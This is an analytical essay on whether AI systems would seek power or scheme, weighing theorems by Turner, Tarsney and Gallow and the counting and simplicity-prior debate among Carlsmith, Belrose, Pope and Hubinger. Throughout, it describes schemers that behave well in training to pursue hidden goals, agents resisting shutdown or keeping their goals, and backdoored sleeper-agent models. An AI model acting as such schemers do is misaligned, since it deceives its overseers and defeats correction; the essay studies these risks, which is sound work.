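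The theorem also covers uncertainty about the goal, and it avoids choosing a prior by permuting the prior too. Suppose we are 90% sure that the machine most prefers being off, 7% sure that it most prefers sorting mail, and 3% sure that it most prefers chess. There are six ways to assign these probabilities to the three outcomes, and four of them make the machine more likely to stay on than to switch itself off. The theorem therefore holds for this prior, even though the prior itself gives a 90% chance that the machine switches itself off.

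Thorstad (2024) makes a similar point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. An agent acts on the beliefs it has, so what it would do under permuted beliefs has no effect on its behaviour. The permutations matter only if the designers or the environment could easily have given the agent a permuted reward function. The theorem yields a prediction only if we also assume that the permuted versions are about equally likely. Tarsney makes this assumption openly, to represent complete ignorance about an agent's final goals.

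### Goals with short descriptions

A prior that favours simple goals does not treat permuted goals as equally likely. Suppose there are only three possible goals, one for each outcome, and we weight them by length as the universal prior weights programs. If "be off" takes 10 bits and the other two take 15 bits each, the probability that the machine stays on is about 6%. If "play chess" takes 10 bits and the others take 15, it is about 97%. With equal weights, it was 67%.

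Some of the symmetry remains, because adding an instruction to swap two outcomes turns any goal into a permuted version of itself. If each instruction takes five bits, a permuted goal has at least 1/32 of the original's weight. In the example with three outcomes, the probability of staying on is then between about 6% and 98% for every mix of reward functions without ties. In a realistic environment, an instruction would need more bits to specify which outcomes to swap, so the range would be wider.

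The number of outcomes also matters less under this prior. With equal weights, the probability that being off is the best outcome falls towards zero as the number of alternatives grows, but with length-based weights, a ten-bit goal of being off has a probability of at least 1 in 1,024 however many there are. Simplicity still doesn't favour shutdown in general, because "avoid being off", a goal that keeps the machine on, may take only a few more bits than "be off".

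### Randomly selected desires

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow puts a probability distribution over the desires of a superintelligence called Sia, instead of counting permutations. Sia's desires assign a number to each way the world could turn out, and Gallow treats all these worlds alike. Each world's number has the same expected value and is equally likely to be any given amount above or below it. Knowing how much Sia likes some worlds gives no information about how much she likes the others.

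With these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Among three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow proves that if the numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many different worlds is an average of many independent numbers, so it usually falls near the middle, and the act is rarely the best or the worst.

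The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The same figures result when one act has a certain outcome, another has two equally likely outcomes and the third has four. Even the least favoured act has at least a 25% chance of being chosen when there are three acts, or 12.5% when there are four. It is also unclear whether this bias makes Sia more dangerous, because acquiring new technology or attacking humanity could leave a great deal to chance.

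In decisions with several stages, the effect can be much larger. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. With 100 prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 99% chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow concludes that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later, which agrees with Turner's theorems.

However, this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Almost all the plans she could make begin with roulette. If Sia picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. She is less likely to play if she reconsiders at each stage.

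Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping current desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two outcomes, and changing her desires would make her future self choose a particular one. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever outcome she now likes better. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, she is comparing the better of two worlds with a third. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with a probability of two thirds, by the same arithmetic as in the example with mail and chess. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

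A commenter on Gallow's draft thought that he had asked the wrong question in comparing pairs of acts, because Sia may be equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans even if nearly all the best plans begin by improving technology. The three-outcome machine shows that this is possible. It is equally likely to rank being off above or below sorting mail, and above or below playing chess, but it stays on in two thirds of cases.

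The commenter proposed an environment in which Sia can make small changes to the world, or improve her technology first and then make larger ones. Gallow answered that he did not know what she would do. He said that more plans might begin with technology, but those plans might leave more to chance. The commenter replied that both effects would disappear if the environment were predictable and the number of available actions stayed the same, but technology would still be an advantage.

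Whether technology would help Sia depends on the prior. Suppose that she can move a dial 100 times, by 0.01 in either direction or not at all. She can reach 201 positions between −1 and 1. Technology that makes each move ten times as large lets her reach 201 positions between −10 and 10. If her goal is to get as close as possible to a random target between −10 and 10, the technology helps for about 90% of targets. But if the values she places on different plans are independent, as Gallow assumes, the technology gives her no advantage, because she has the same number of plans with or without it.

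The commenter suggested a distribution in which similar worlds can have similar values, and admitted that the result depends somewhat on the distribution. Similar values seem more realistic, because two worlds that differ by one grain of sand would have related values under most goals. Gallow agrees that objections should target his choice of probabilities, but asks critics to say which distribution he should use instead.

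### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Thorstad thinks counting permutations is a poor guide to what an agent with any moral understanding would do. An agent that meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values favour one of the harmful acts, but this is no reason to expect a decent agent to harm her. However, few people would start from ignorance about a decent agent's values, while the theorems' defenders are considering agents whose values nobody knows. Thorstad replies that designers will choose the rewards, and that the claim that choosing them well is difficult needs a separate argument.

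He also shows that a designer could easily change the count by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. These states could be counting one sheep, counting two sheep and so on. If the machine that could sort mail or play chess had ten Dreamland states instead of one "off" state, ten of the 12 outcomes would be in Dreamland, and about 83% of permutations would favour going there.

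A defender of the theorems could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same. But then the number of states doesn't predict behaviour, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state fails. The defender could instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. The defender could reply that the outside world has far more states than any Dreamland a designer could build. But counting states still requires deciding which differences between them matter, and this decision affects the result much as the choice of programming language affects the weights of programs.

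Thorstad finds a similar gap in an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which divides the universe into regions. An agent takes resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever it can use them better elsewhere, and from a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. But if designers give a high weight to the region where humans live, the theorem implies that the agent will move resources towards humans.

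Even agents that want power may not want enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help most agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow likewise points out that being a billionaire would be useful to him, but not worth the time it would take.

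*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) considers whether flawed training could produce agents that go that far. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that care about something else enough to outweigh that concern. Thorstad thinks the known examples of agents learning wrong goals are much milder and often involve very simple systems. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake.

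He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise the problem when someone points it out, but is weak evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal on its own.

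Replying in part to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier work, Tarsney accepts that the existing theorems depend too heavily on particular kinds of reward and environment. He considers any finite decision tree and any utility function over the final outcomes, and still concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But without information about an agent's goals, it is often impossible to tell which of its options gives it more power, and in those cases the result predicts nothing. He expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents that could disempower humanity.

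## Counting the programs that scheme

If developers test an agent with a randomly drawn goal and retrain it whenever it misbehaves, almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to behave well for a while and pass the tests. An agent that behaved well for that reason would be scheming. Some people argue that training is likely to produce scheming because so many goals could lead to it. Their argument follows the same steps as the one about randomly drawn programs, except that the filter is high reward in training and the motive is a hidden long-term goal.

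Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, sets out two versions of the counting argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. Training often splits a system's work into episodes and rewards each one separately. A system that isn't scheming gets high reward because of something it wants within the episode, such as finishing the task, and only fairly specific goals fit the reward that closely. A schemer wants something beyond the episode. It could be paperclips, prime numbers or a galaxy full of statues, because any of these goals gives it a reason to collect reward now and pursue the goal later. According to the strict version, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

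Suppose there are a million possible goals. Ten of them lead directly to high reward, half a million lead to it through scheming, and the rest lead to low reward. If all goals are equally likely, a system that gets high reward has a 99.998% chance of being a schemer.

On the hazy version of the counting argument, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a system to end up scheming while getting high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training wouldn't select a schemer. Someone who puts the probability of scheming at 10% could accept this and still reject the strict version. Carlsmith favours the hazy version, though he concedes that it is "not especially principled". He also thinks some version of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for expecting scheming, or at least those he finds most convincing.

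### A parallel argument about overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use the same reasoning to "prove" the false claim that trained neural networks should overfit, meaning that they give the right answers on their training data and bad answers on new data. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, but a network that overfits can do almost anything on new data. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one.

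Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers, from an experiment that Caballero and colleagues published in 2022. If each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, there are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of these sums, right or wrong, to every pair. There are 19,999^100,000,000 such functions, or about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828, and storing one would take about 179 megabytes.

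The training set contained 992 problems, and 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions, or about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561, answer all of them correctly. A rough calculation with logarithms suggests that only 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these functions also gets more than half of the other problems right, a share too small for the software that Belrose and Pope tried. Yet networks trained on the 992 problems do generalise to new ones.

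Before deep learning, many researchers took this kind of argument seriously and assumed that a model with more parameters than data points was bound to overfit. But neural networks generalise even though they can also represent functions that don't. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.

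Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments are unsound in this field, and they reject even the hazy version because there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. In his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Alex Turner quotes a draft of their post at length and likewise says the counting argument provides about zero evidence.

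The figure of 0.1% doesn't follow from the parody, because removing an argument for a high probability does not establish a low one. Matthew Barnett, who agreed that both versions are weak, made a similar objection in the comments. He thought it was too early for such confidence, and suggested that developers might accidentally reward scheming through the data and tasks they train on. Belrose replied that she saw no need to address this without a concrete proposal. But an accidental reward would make scheming likely even if the counting argument fails, so the possibility is relevant to the 0.1% figure.

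Carlsmith defended the hazy version of the argument in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In his example, Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Weighting each restaurant equally would give a 91% probability that he ate Chinese food, but Carlsmith says only that the probability should be "hefty". We then learn that Bob could also choose from 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting would have favoured a cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this mistake tells us much about where Bob eats.

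On this view, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if the preference that prevents overfitting would also prevent scheming. Carlsmith asks what that preference could be. A preference for networks that behave the same way during and after training might not exclude schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. A preference for simplicity might even favour schemers, because their goals can be very simple.

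The analogy understates the failure. Overfitting and scheming both depend on which network the same training method produces when many would do equally well in training, whereas Bob's tastes in food and entertainment may be unrelated. If counting functions gave odds of overfitting that were wrong by a factor of 10^185,000,000, it deserves almost no weight as evidence about scheming. Carlsmith can still say that we don't know which networks training tends to produce, but his hazy argument is then mainly a warning against confident predictions, including predictions of scheming.

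### Counting functions or weighing programs

Evan Hubinger objected that the parody gives equal weight to functions, when it should weigh the programs that compute them. He gave the example of a learner with a universal prior that sees data points on a line and can either learn the line or memorise the points. Many programs implement the line, including the shortest one with any amount of junk added. The argument that memorising should win, because a learner that memorises the points can do anything elsewhere, mistakenly counts only one way to implement the line.

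Suppose the line takes a 100-bit program, and a program that memorises the points takes 300 bits. By the spare-bits argument, the line has 2^200 times the weight of the memorising program. That program's weight already includes the vast number of ways the bits after it can specify what it does on other inputs.

Under this prior, counting gives correct predictions about generalisation. Hubinger said that his own counting arguments had never been about functions, and that counting functions is never sound. Some readers had understood him differently, partly because of a talk in which he compared types of AI system to religious figures. In the talk, he said there is essentially one Christ, who wants exactly the right things, several Martin Luthers, who follow the Bible but can locate it in different ways, and a huge number of Pascals, who can care about anything. A critic objected that if Hubinger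 was counting programs, he could not say there was only one system of some kind, since many programs behave identically. Hubinger answered that the talk was a simplified presentation.

Hubinger described the universal prior as indifferent because each bit on the input tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as in the coin-flip derivation. Belrose replied that a prior that exponentially favours short programs makes a substantive assumption about what is likely, so it is not indifferent. She also said that no probability distribution can give every infinite string equal probability. Read literally, this is wrong, because coin flips give every infinite string a probability of zero, and they give equal probability to all initial segments of the same length. But she is right that the prior contains an assumption. Treating 0 and 1 as equally likely for each bit favours programs that read few bits,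 just as treating all functions as equally likely favours those that look like noise.

She also replied that none of this necessarily applies to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger agreed that the universal prior is badly wrong about networks in some ways. He said he had used it only to expose an error in reasoning, and that any consistent formalism would do, including one limited to algorithms of a fixed size. He would be happy to count over the actual parameters of a network, but he didn't think anyone understood them well enough.

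Belrose pointed to existing mathematical models of very wide networks and challenged Hubinger to make the argument with one of them. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of counting argument he liked, but that it is hard to get from low-level properties of networks to something like deception, and he didn't offer such an argument. He had therefore defended counting programs as a method without using it to show that scheming is likely in trained networks.

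Belrose and Hubinger disagreed partly about words. Belrose said the correct calculation would use the distribution from which developers draw a network's initial parameters. She wouldn't call this a counting argument, because it starts from a known random process and not from ignorance. A reader of the draft said it had explained the error as counting functions instead of parameter settings, which Hubinger would have accepted. The published post attributed the error to the principle of indifference in general, and Belrose defended that change.

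Hubinger put more trust in experiments, and cited his *Sleeper Agents* study, in which language models were trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Further safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. He first said this disproved the idea that training naturally eliminates such reasoning. A critic objected that the experimenters had deliberately trained the behaviour in, so it might be more persistent than deception that arose as a means to some other goal. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" may have been too strong, but still thought the result was strong evidence. The result concerns whether deception survives once it exists, not how likely it is to appear, which is what a counting argument is meant to estimate.

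### Bertrand's chords

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a problem that shows why this is ambiguous. An equilateral triangle is drawn with its corners on a circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. If we draw one at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

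| What we pick at random | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two points on the circle, which we join | With one corner of the triangle at the first point, the second point lies on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| A point on a randomly chosen radius, through which we draw the chord at right angles to the radius | The point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
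| A point inside the circle, which becomes the chord's midpoint | The point lies inside a circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each method makes a uniform choice of some kind. Midpoints spread evenly over the disc mostly lie far from its centre, while points spread evenly along a radius do not. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

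Belrose and Pope give simpler examples. If we divide the future into an event happening and not happening, indifference gives every event a probability of 50%. If we treat every orientation a die can have in the air as an equally likely final position, it should often come to rest on a corner. Dice land on each face a sixth of the time because people designed them to.

Yet indifference often works without any such design. Carlsmith asked how likely it is that Mortimer P. Snodgrass is the murderer if we know only that one of the 1,000 people in his town did it. About one in a thousand seems right, and he asked how Belrose and Pope would explain that. Another commenter wondered whether people are good at dividing everyday situations into comparable options. That would explain the murder case, since people are natural units and nobody would count households or surnames instead. But possible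 minds have no obvious units, and we could count functions, programs, parameter settings or goals.

In May 2026, a post on LessWrong applied Bertrand's problem to AI and compared choosing what to count with choosing a map projection. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Similarly, reducing a complicated mind to a point in a space of goals may distort how common each kind of mind appears.

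A critic replied that this only shifts the question to how the space is defined, and that almost none of the many possible definitions give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The critic's example was the space of all possible parameter settings for an enormous neural network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but very few of those would be friendly, and making friendliness likely would require adding very specific information to the distribution. The author called this reply "a counting argument about counting arguments".

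The counting argument is stronger than that makes it sound. Bertrand's three answers differ by a factor of two at most, and a target that is tiny under every plausible measure is still tiny if people disagree about its exact size. A commenter on a critical review of Belrose and Pope's post argued similarly that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. The parody also doesn't apply to the critic's parameter-counting example, because weighting parameter settings equally doesn't weight functions equally.

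The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most might produce blobs of brain. But evolution has made many intelligent animals with legs because it selected for legs. Whether training can select for friendliness as reliably depends on how training works, and we can't infer it from the size of the space of possible programs.

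The critic's own numbers support the author here. The critic guessed offhand that a random superintelligent network has a one in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, but raised this to about 20% for a network that had first learned from large amounts of data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. Moving from one in 10^9999 to even odds takes about 33,000 bits of evidence, or about four kilobytes. Training sets are vastly larger than that, though few of their bits may bear on friendliness. The critic's probability therefore depends almost entirely on what training does. The author granted that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the more the count differs from how developers actually train systems.

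"Friendly" is also a narrower target than many uses of AI require. The reviewer of Belrose and Pope's post, who doubted the counting argument, asked why, if most ways of generalising are bad, image classifiers work and assistants trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. The commenter who had replied to the review still thought that the bad ways of generalising would outweigh the good ones, even for modest targets such as deference to humans. Neither had calculated this for an actual network.

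Gyges also compares these arguments with creationist ones. Mutations are random, but selection keeps the useful ones, so evolution never has to find a working protein in one draw. Working proteins also resemble one another. The proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96% identical, so it is much easier to get one from the other than to get either from scratch. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people produced, while a truly random network would just output noise. Gyges applies the same criticism to a 2024 paper by van Rooij and co-authors. They argued that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, partly because even a 15-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, but autocorrect also faces a huge number of possibilities and works well enough.

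The comparison with proteins is strongest against people who treat a superintelligence's goal as if it were picked at random, and weaker against the counting argument for scheming. Selection can build a protein gradually because each improvement helps the animal survive. Training can build a harmless goal in the same way only if harmless goals earn more reward than goals that lead to scheming, and the counting argument assumes that they don't.

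### Unspecified bits and hidden goals

The argument that schemers are numerous and the argument that they are simple may be two versions of the same argument. In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, Steven Byrnes compared the list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on with the single entry "the goal is helpfulness". The counting argument relies on the list being much longer, while the simplicity argument relies on "the goal is" being a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that stops after "the goal is" will use whatever happens to come next in memory as its goal.

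This is the same as the spare-bits argument. Suppose a program uses a million bits for everything except its goal, and the next 20 bits specify the goal. There are 2^20 ways to fill in those bits, about a million, and only one specifies helpfulness. Under the universal prior, all these programs together therefore have about a million times the weight of the helpful one, which is the same ratio we get from counting them.

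The parody about overfitting doesn't affect this argument. Training examples rule out most programs that can't add. But if every long-term goal leads a capable program to give the answers its developers want, the examples can't rule out any of those goals. The 20 bits then stay as random as they were before training.

The reviewer had argued that we learn little from counting possibilities once we have data. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the probability of heads is close to 60%. The reviewer also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though countless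 strange goals would have fitted the new episodes equally well.

Byrnes replied that the game-playing agent was far too simple to scheme, so its behaviour revealed what it had learned. He conceded that counting provides negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is ruled out for other reasons. The argument therefore requires systems that already understand their training and can plan around it, and Byrnes treats that ability as part of the filter. He also noted that deception takes extra computation, so a prior that penalises running time gives schemers less weight.

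Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, restated the intuition without using leftover memory. A system that does well in training needs to compute many long-range predictions about the world, but only one quantity that closely tracks its reward. If its goal is a pointer to one of the quantities it already computes, most possible pointers lead to something other than reward. With 1,023 long-range predictions, one estimate of reward and ten-bit pointers, a randomly chosen pointer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leading to the estimate of reward.

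Greenblatt's version assumes that the pointers have equal weights. Training uses the estimate of reward all the time and may use many of the predictions only occasionally, so a pointer to reward could be much easier to learn. The 20-bit example has the same weakness, because a network trained on human writing has had to represent what people want in great detail, and "do what they want" may be shorter than "aardvark" in its internal language. A commenter called Ryan restated Hubinger's mathematics, and one participant who read the restatement concluded that it no longer involved counting, only a simplicity argument and the empirical claim that training is more likely to produce goals with shorter descriptions.

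### Does an AI have a goal slot?

Byrnes's figure of 20 bits assumes that the program has a goal slot, a separate part that holds a goal, and that the rest of the program pursues whatever goal is in it. Belrose and Pope deny that trained systems will have a goal slot. In their view, which they call goal reductionism, a system learns many habits that depend on context, and people may then describe the result as pursuing a goal. According to the opposing view, goal realism, the goal is the underlying cause of the behaviour.

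They bring this up because the philosopher Michael Huemer tries to rescue the principle of indifference by restricting it to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If goals explain behaviour, this rule might allow us to spread probability evenly over goals but not over functions. The strict counting argument would then survive even though its parody failed. Belrose described the attack on goal slots as a fallback, needed only if someone still accepts some form of indifference.

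One of their reasons is that a specialised system usually needs fewer resources. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information and general methods that are useless for its current one. This is convincing for a system with one job, but a general planner can be the shorter program when there are many jobs, as with the broader intelligence tests. Even then, the system has to find out from its instructions which job to do. The user's instructions, rather than leftover bits, then fill the slot for its goal, so broad training could favour reusable planning without favouring a hidden goal.

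Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit internal objective may not be the system's goal in any useful sense. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate N treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a very large N, they expect the planner to find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without operating, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital.

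For moderate N, a simple bound supports Belrose and Pope. Picking the best of N plans makes any kind of plan at most N times as likely as in a single draw. If the language model proposes blackmail once in a billion plans, choosing the best of 1,000 raises this to at most one in a million. For very large N, the bound is too loose to be useful, and the outcome depends on which plans the classifier rates highest. Belrose and Pope's expectation is plausible for a classifier trained on old hospital records. It is less clearly right for a system that searches by reasoning about consequences and checks its plans against a detailed model of the world.

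Belrose and Pope take their last example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. Both aims serve the frog equally well as long as most dots are flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact about the frog's aim, and that evolution and training only have to produce the right behaviour in likely situations. But David Mathers, a commenter, pointed out that a representation can exist without a precise meaning. Some pattern of firing neurons makes the frog snap, and changing that pattern would change the frog's behaviour, even if nothing settles whether the pattern means "fly" or "dot".

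Human behaviour is also hard to describe without goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and has that aim in mind while comparing flights. Greenblatt doubted that humans have a goal slot exactly, but thought that some changes to a brain would make a person consistently pursue different ends. Belrose said that she and Pope had not meant to deny that goals describe some AIs well. Both sides relied on arguments and examples, and nobody in the exchange cited an experiment that looked for a goal slot in a trained network.

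The answer could reverse the result even if the prior stays the same. In the example with 20 free bits, nearly every completion has a goal other than helpfulness, so if all those goals lead to scheming, schemers are favoured by about a million to one. Suppose instead that there is no slot. The well-behaved program is then already complete, and a schemer needs extra code to recognise when it can safely stop behaving well. There may be many versions of that code, but specifying each one also takes bits. If the part that all the versions share takes 20 bits, then together they have about a millionth of the well-behaved program's weight, for the same reason that the programs that deliberately spoiled some of their test answers had so little.

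The strict argument therefore holds only if a capable system has a slot, training leaves the slot's contents almost untouched, and harmless contents are rare under the weights used. Belrose and Pope have shown that counting functions can't establish any of this, and Carlsmith had not relied on the strict argument. His hazy argument still counts against a confident figure like 0.1%, but only while we don't know what training favours. In his reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he wrote that he would gladly give counting arguments less attention if someone produced real evidence that training disfavours schemers.

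## Priors that also charge for running time

A schemer may need more computation than a well-behaved program, even if its code is shorter, because it has to reason about when to behave. The universal prior gives a program the same weight whether it finishes in a second or runs for longer than the age of the universe. A prior that also gives less weight to programs with longer running times can therefore rank motives differently.

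### Levin's cost and the speed prior

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time in a single cost. For an n-bit program that finishes after t steps, the cost is

n + log2 t

The penalty for running time comes from a method of searching for an unknown program. Suppose we can recognise the solution to a problem but don't know which program produces it. We run all programs side by side and give each n-bit program a share of 2^-n of the computer's time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after the whole search has taken about 2^n × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is n + log2 t. If we turn this logarithm into a weight, as the universal prior does with length, the program gets 2^-n ÷ t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

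Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is based on a similar search that proceeds in phases. In phase i, every program of n bits, for n up to i, runs for 2^(i−n) steps. We pick phase i with probability 2^(−i) and pick a program by coin flips. A program's weight is the probability that we pick it together with a phase in which it finishes. For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 20 and in every later phase. We pick one of those phases with probability 2^(−19) and the program with probability 2^(−10), so its weight is 2^(−29). In general, an n-bit program that needs t steps has a weight of about 2^(−2n) ÷ t.

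Length counts twice in this formula, because a longer program is less likely to come up in the coin flips and also gets less time in each phase. So despite its name, the speed prior favors short but slow programs more than Levin's cost does. Making a program one bit shorter offsets doubling its running time under Levin's cost, and quadrupling it under the speed prior.

The speed prior is also computable. The phases after phase i have a total probability of 2^-i, so running the first i phases gives the weight of any output to within 2^-i. By Putnam's argument, there are therefore computable sequences that it never learns to predict.

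Neither penalty matters much unless running times differ enormously. In the earlier example, the power-gatherer was ten bits shorter than its rival, so under Levin's cost it ranks below its rival only if it takes more than 1,024 times as long to run.

### Three systems that behave equally well

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares three kinds of trained system, first by simplicity and then by speed. This is the talk with one Christ, several Martin Luthers and a huge number of Pascals. All three kinds understand exactly what their developers want and behave perfectly in training, even if the developers search for situations in which they might slip up and train on those too. They differ in why they behave well:

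- An internally aligned system (Christ) contains a description of the developers' objective and wants that objective for its own sake.
- A corrigibly aligned system (Luther) contains a pointer to wherever it can find out what the developers want. Hubinger compares it to a duckling, which follows the first thing it sees and not its mother as such.
- A deceptively aligned system (Pascal) is a schemer with some other long-term goal.

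Hubinger imagines each system as a model of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. All three systems need roughly the same model and planning procedure to do well, so the difference in length comes from the objective. The first system must describe everything the developers want. The second must describe a pointer that correctly identifies what they want in every situation. The third needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as gold coins or paperclips. As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the first two systems get longer and the third does not, so a preference for simplicity eventually favours deception.

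Someone in the audience objected that a deceptive system must be more complex, because it needs its own goal as well as a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that such a system needs more computation but not a longer description. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't have to encode what the developers want, because the system can infer this from its model of the world each time it runs.

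For the same reason, the deceptive system is slower than the internally aligned one. Each time, it has to work out that getting gold coins later requires doing the developers' task now, while the internally aligned system just does the task. Hubinger still expected training to favour deception by default, but he did not know by how much. He said that a ten-bit disadvantage for the well-behaved systems would be fairly easy to overcome, but that a 10,000-bit disadvantage might require a fundamentally different way of training.

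### What a simple goal saves

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith doubts that the schemer's simpler goal saves much. A system that understands its developers already has a description of what they want, so its goal can simply point to that description, as in Greenblatt's version of the counting argument. A reader of Hubinger's talk noted that a deceptive system also has to connect its planning to that description to behave well in training.

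If the model of the world contains a million concepts, a pointer to any one of them takes at most 20 bits. Suppose that "what the developers want" takes all 20 and "paperclips" takes five. The schemer then saves 15 bits, which is less than one parameter stored at 16-bit precision, and large models have many billions of parameters. Carlsmith expects the saving to be small and thinks the extra computation needed for the schemer's reasoning could plausibly outweigh it.

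Under the universal prior, however, a 15-bit saving gives the schemer odds of about 33,000 to one. The saving is small only if training is too coarse to respond to differences of a few bits.

Levin's cost would barely reduce the schemer's advantage. The cost rises by 0.014 bits if the extra reasoning adds 1% to the computation, and by one bit if it doubles the computation. The schemer would lose a 15-bit saving only if it ran about 33,000 times as long as the well-behaved program, or about a billion times as long under Schmidhuber's speed prior. Charging for running time therefore counts against schemers, but it would outweigh their advantage only if the penalty were much steeper than a logarithm.

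A hard limit on computation is one such penalty. Hubinger points out that a neural network's size usually limits how much it can compute before it answers. If the task already takes all of that computation, a schemer will do the task slightly worse, and training will push against the scheming. If the network has computation to spare, it can scheme without doing the task worse. A schemer could also save computation by reasoning about its situation only occasionally and otherwise following a rule such as "behave well unless something unusual happens."

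The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to a system's slowest answer or to its average running time. Hubinger suggests that a model that writes out its reasoning before answering may be under pressure to keep the average low. Such a model would have a reason to answer easy questions without scheming, but on questions that already need a lot of reasoning, a few extra steps for scheming would hardly change the total.

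### Fast programs and new data

Developers could deliberately try to favour fast programs. Hubinger thinks this would give them worse systems, and his main evidence is an experiment on language models trained to translate. As the models get bigger, their error on new text falls, then rises, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The error peaks at about the size where the models first fit their training data almost perfectly. Hubinger takes this to be the size a speed prior would select, since a smaller model does less computation. He concludes that the regularities in real data are simple but not necessarily fast to compute.

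The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion. A model with fewer parameters does less computation, but it is also smaller, so the same peak could be evidence against favoring small models. A model at the peak can barely fit its data, so training can reach few solutions that fit. A prior that combines length with time would be spread over many programs that fit, and could give more weight to a large but simple one.

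Hubinger's broader claim, which does not depend on that experiment, is that almost every prior people write down to exclude deception ends up favouring something like lookup tables. A table answers in very few steps, so a prior based only on speed would tend to favour one, even though it can't answer questions that aren't in it. Levin's cost and Schmidhuber's prior both avoid this by penalising length as well, but the length penalty is what gave the schemer its advantage.

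### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

A circuit is a network of simple gates. Each gate computes once, so a circuit's size is also the amount of computation it does, and every extra step of reasoning needs extra gates. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", an optimiser with a goal of its own.

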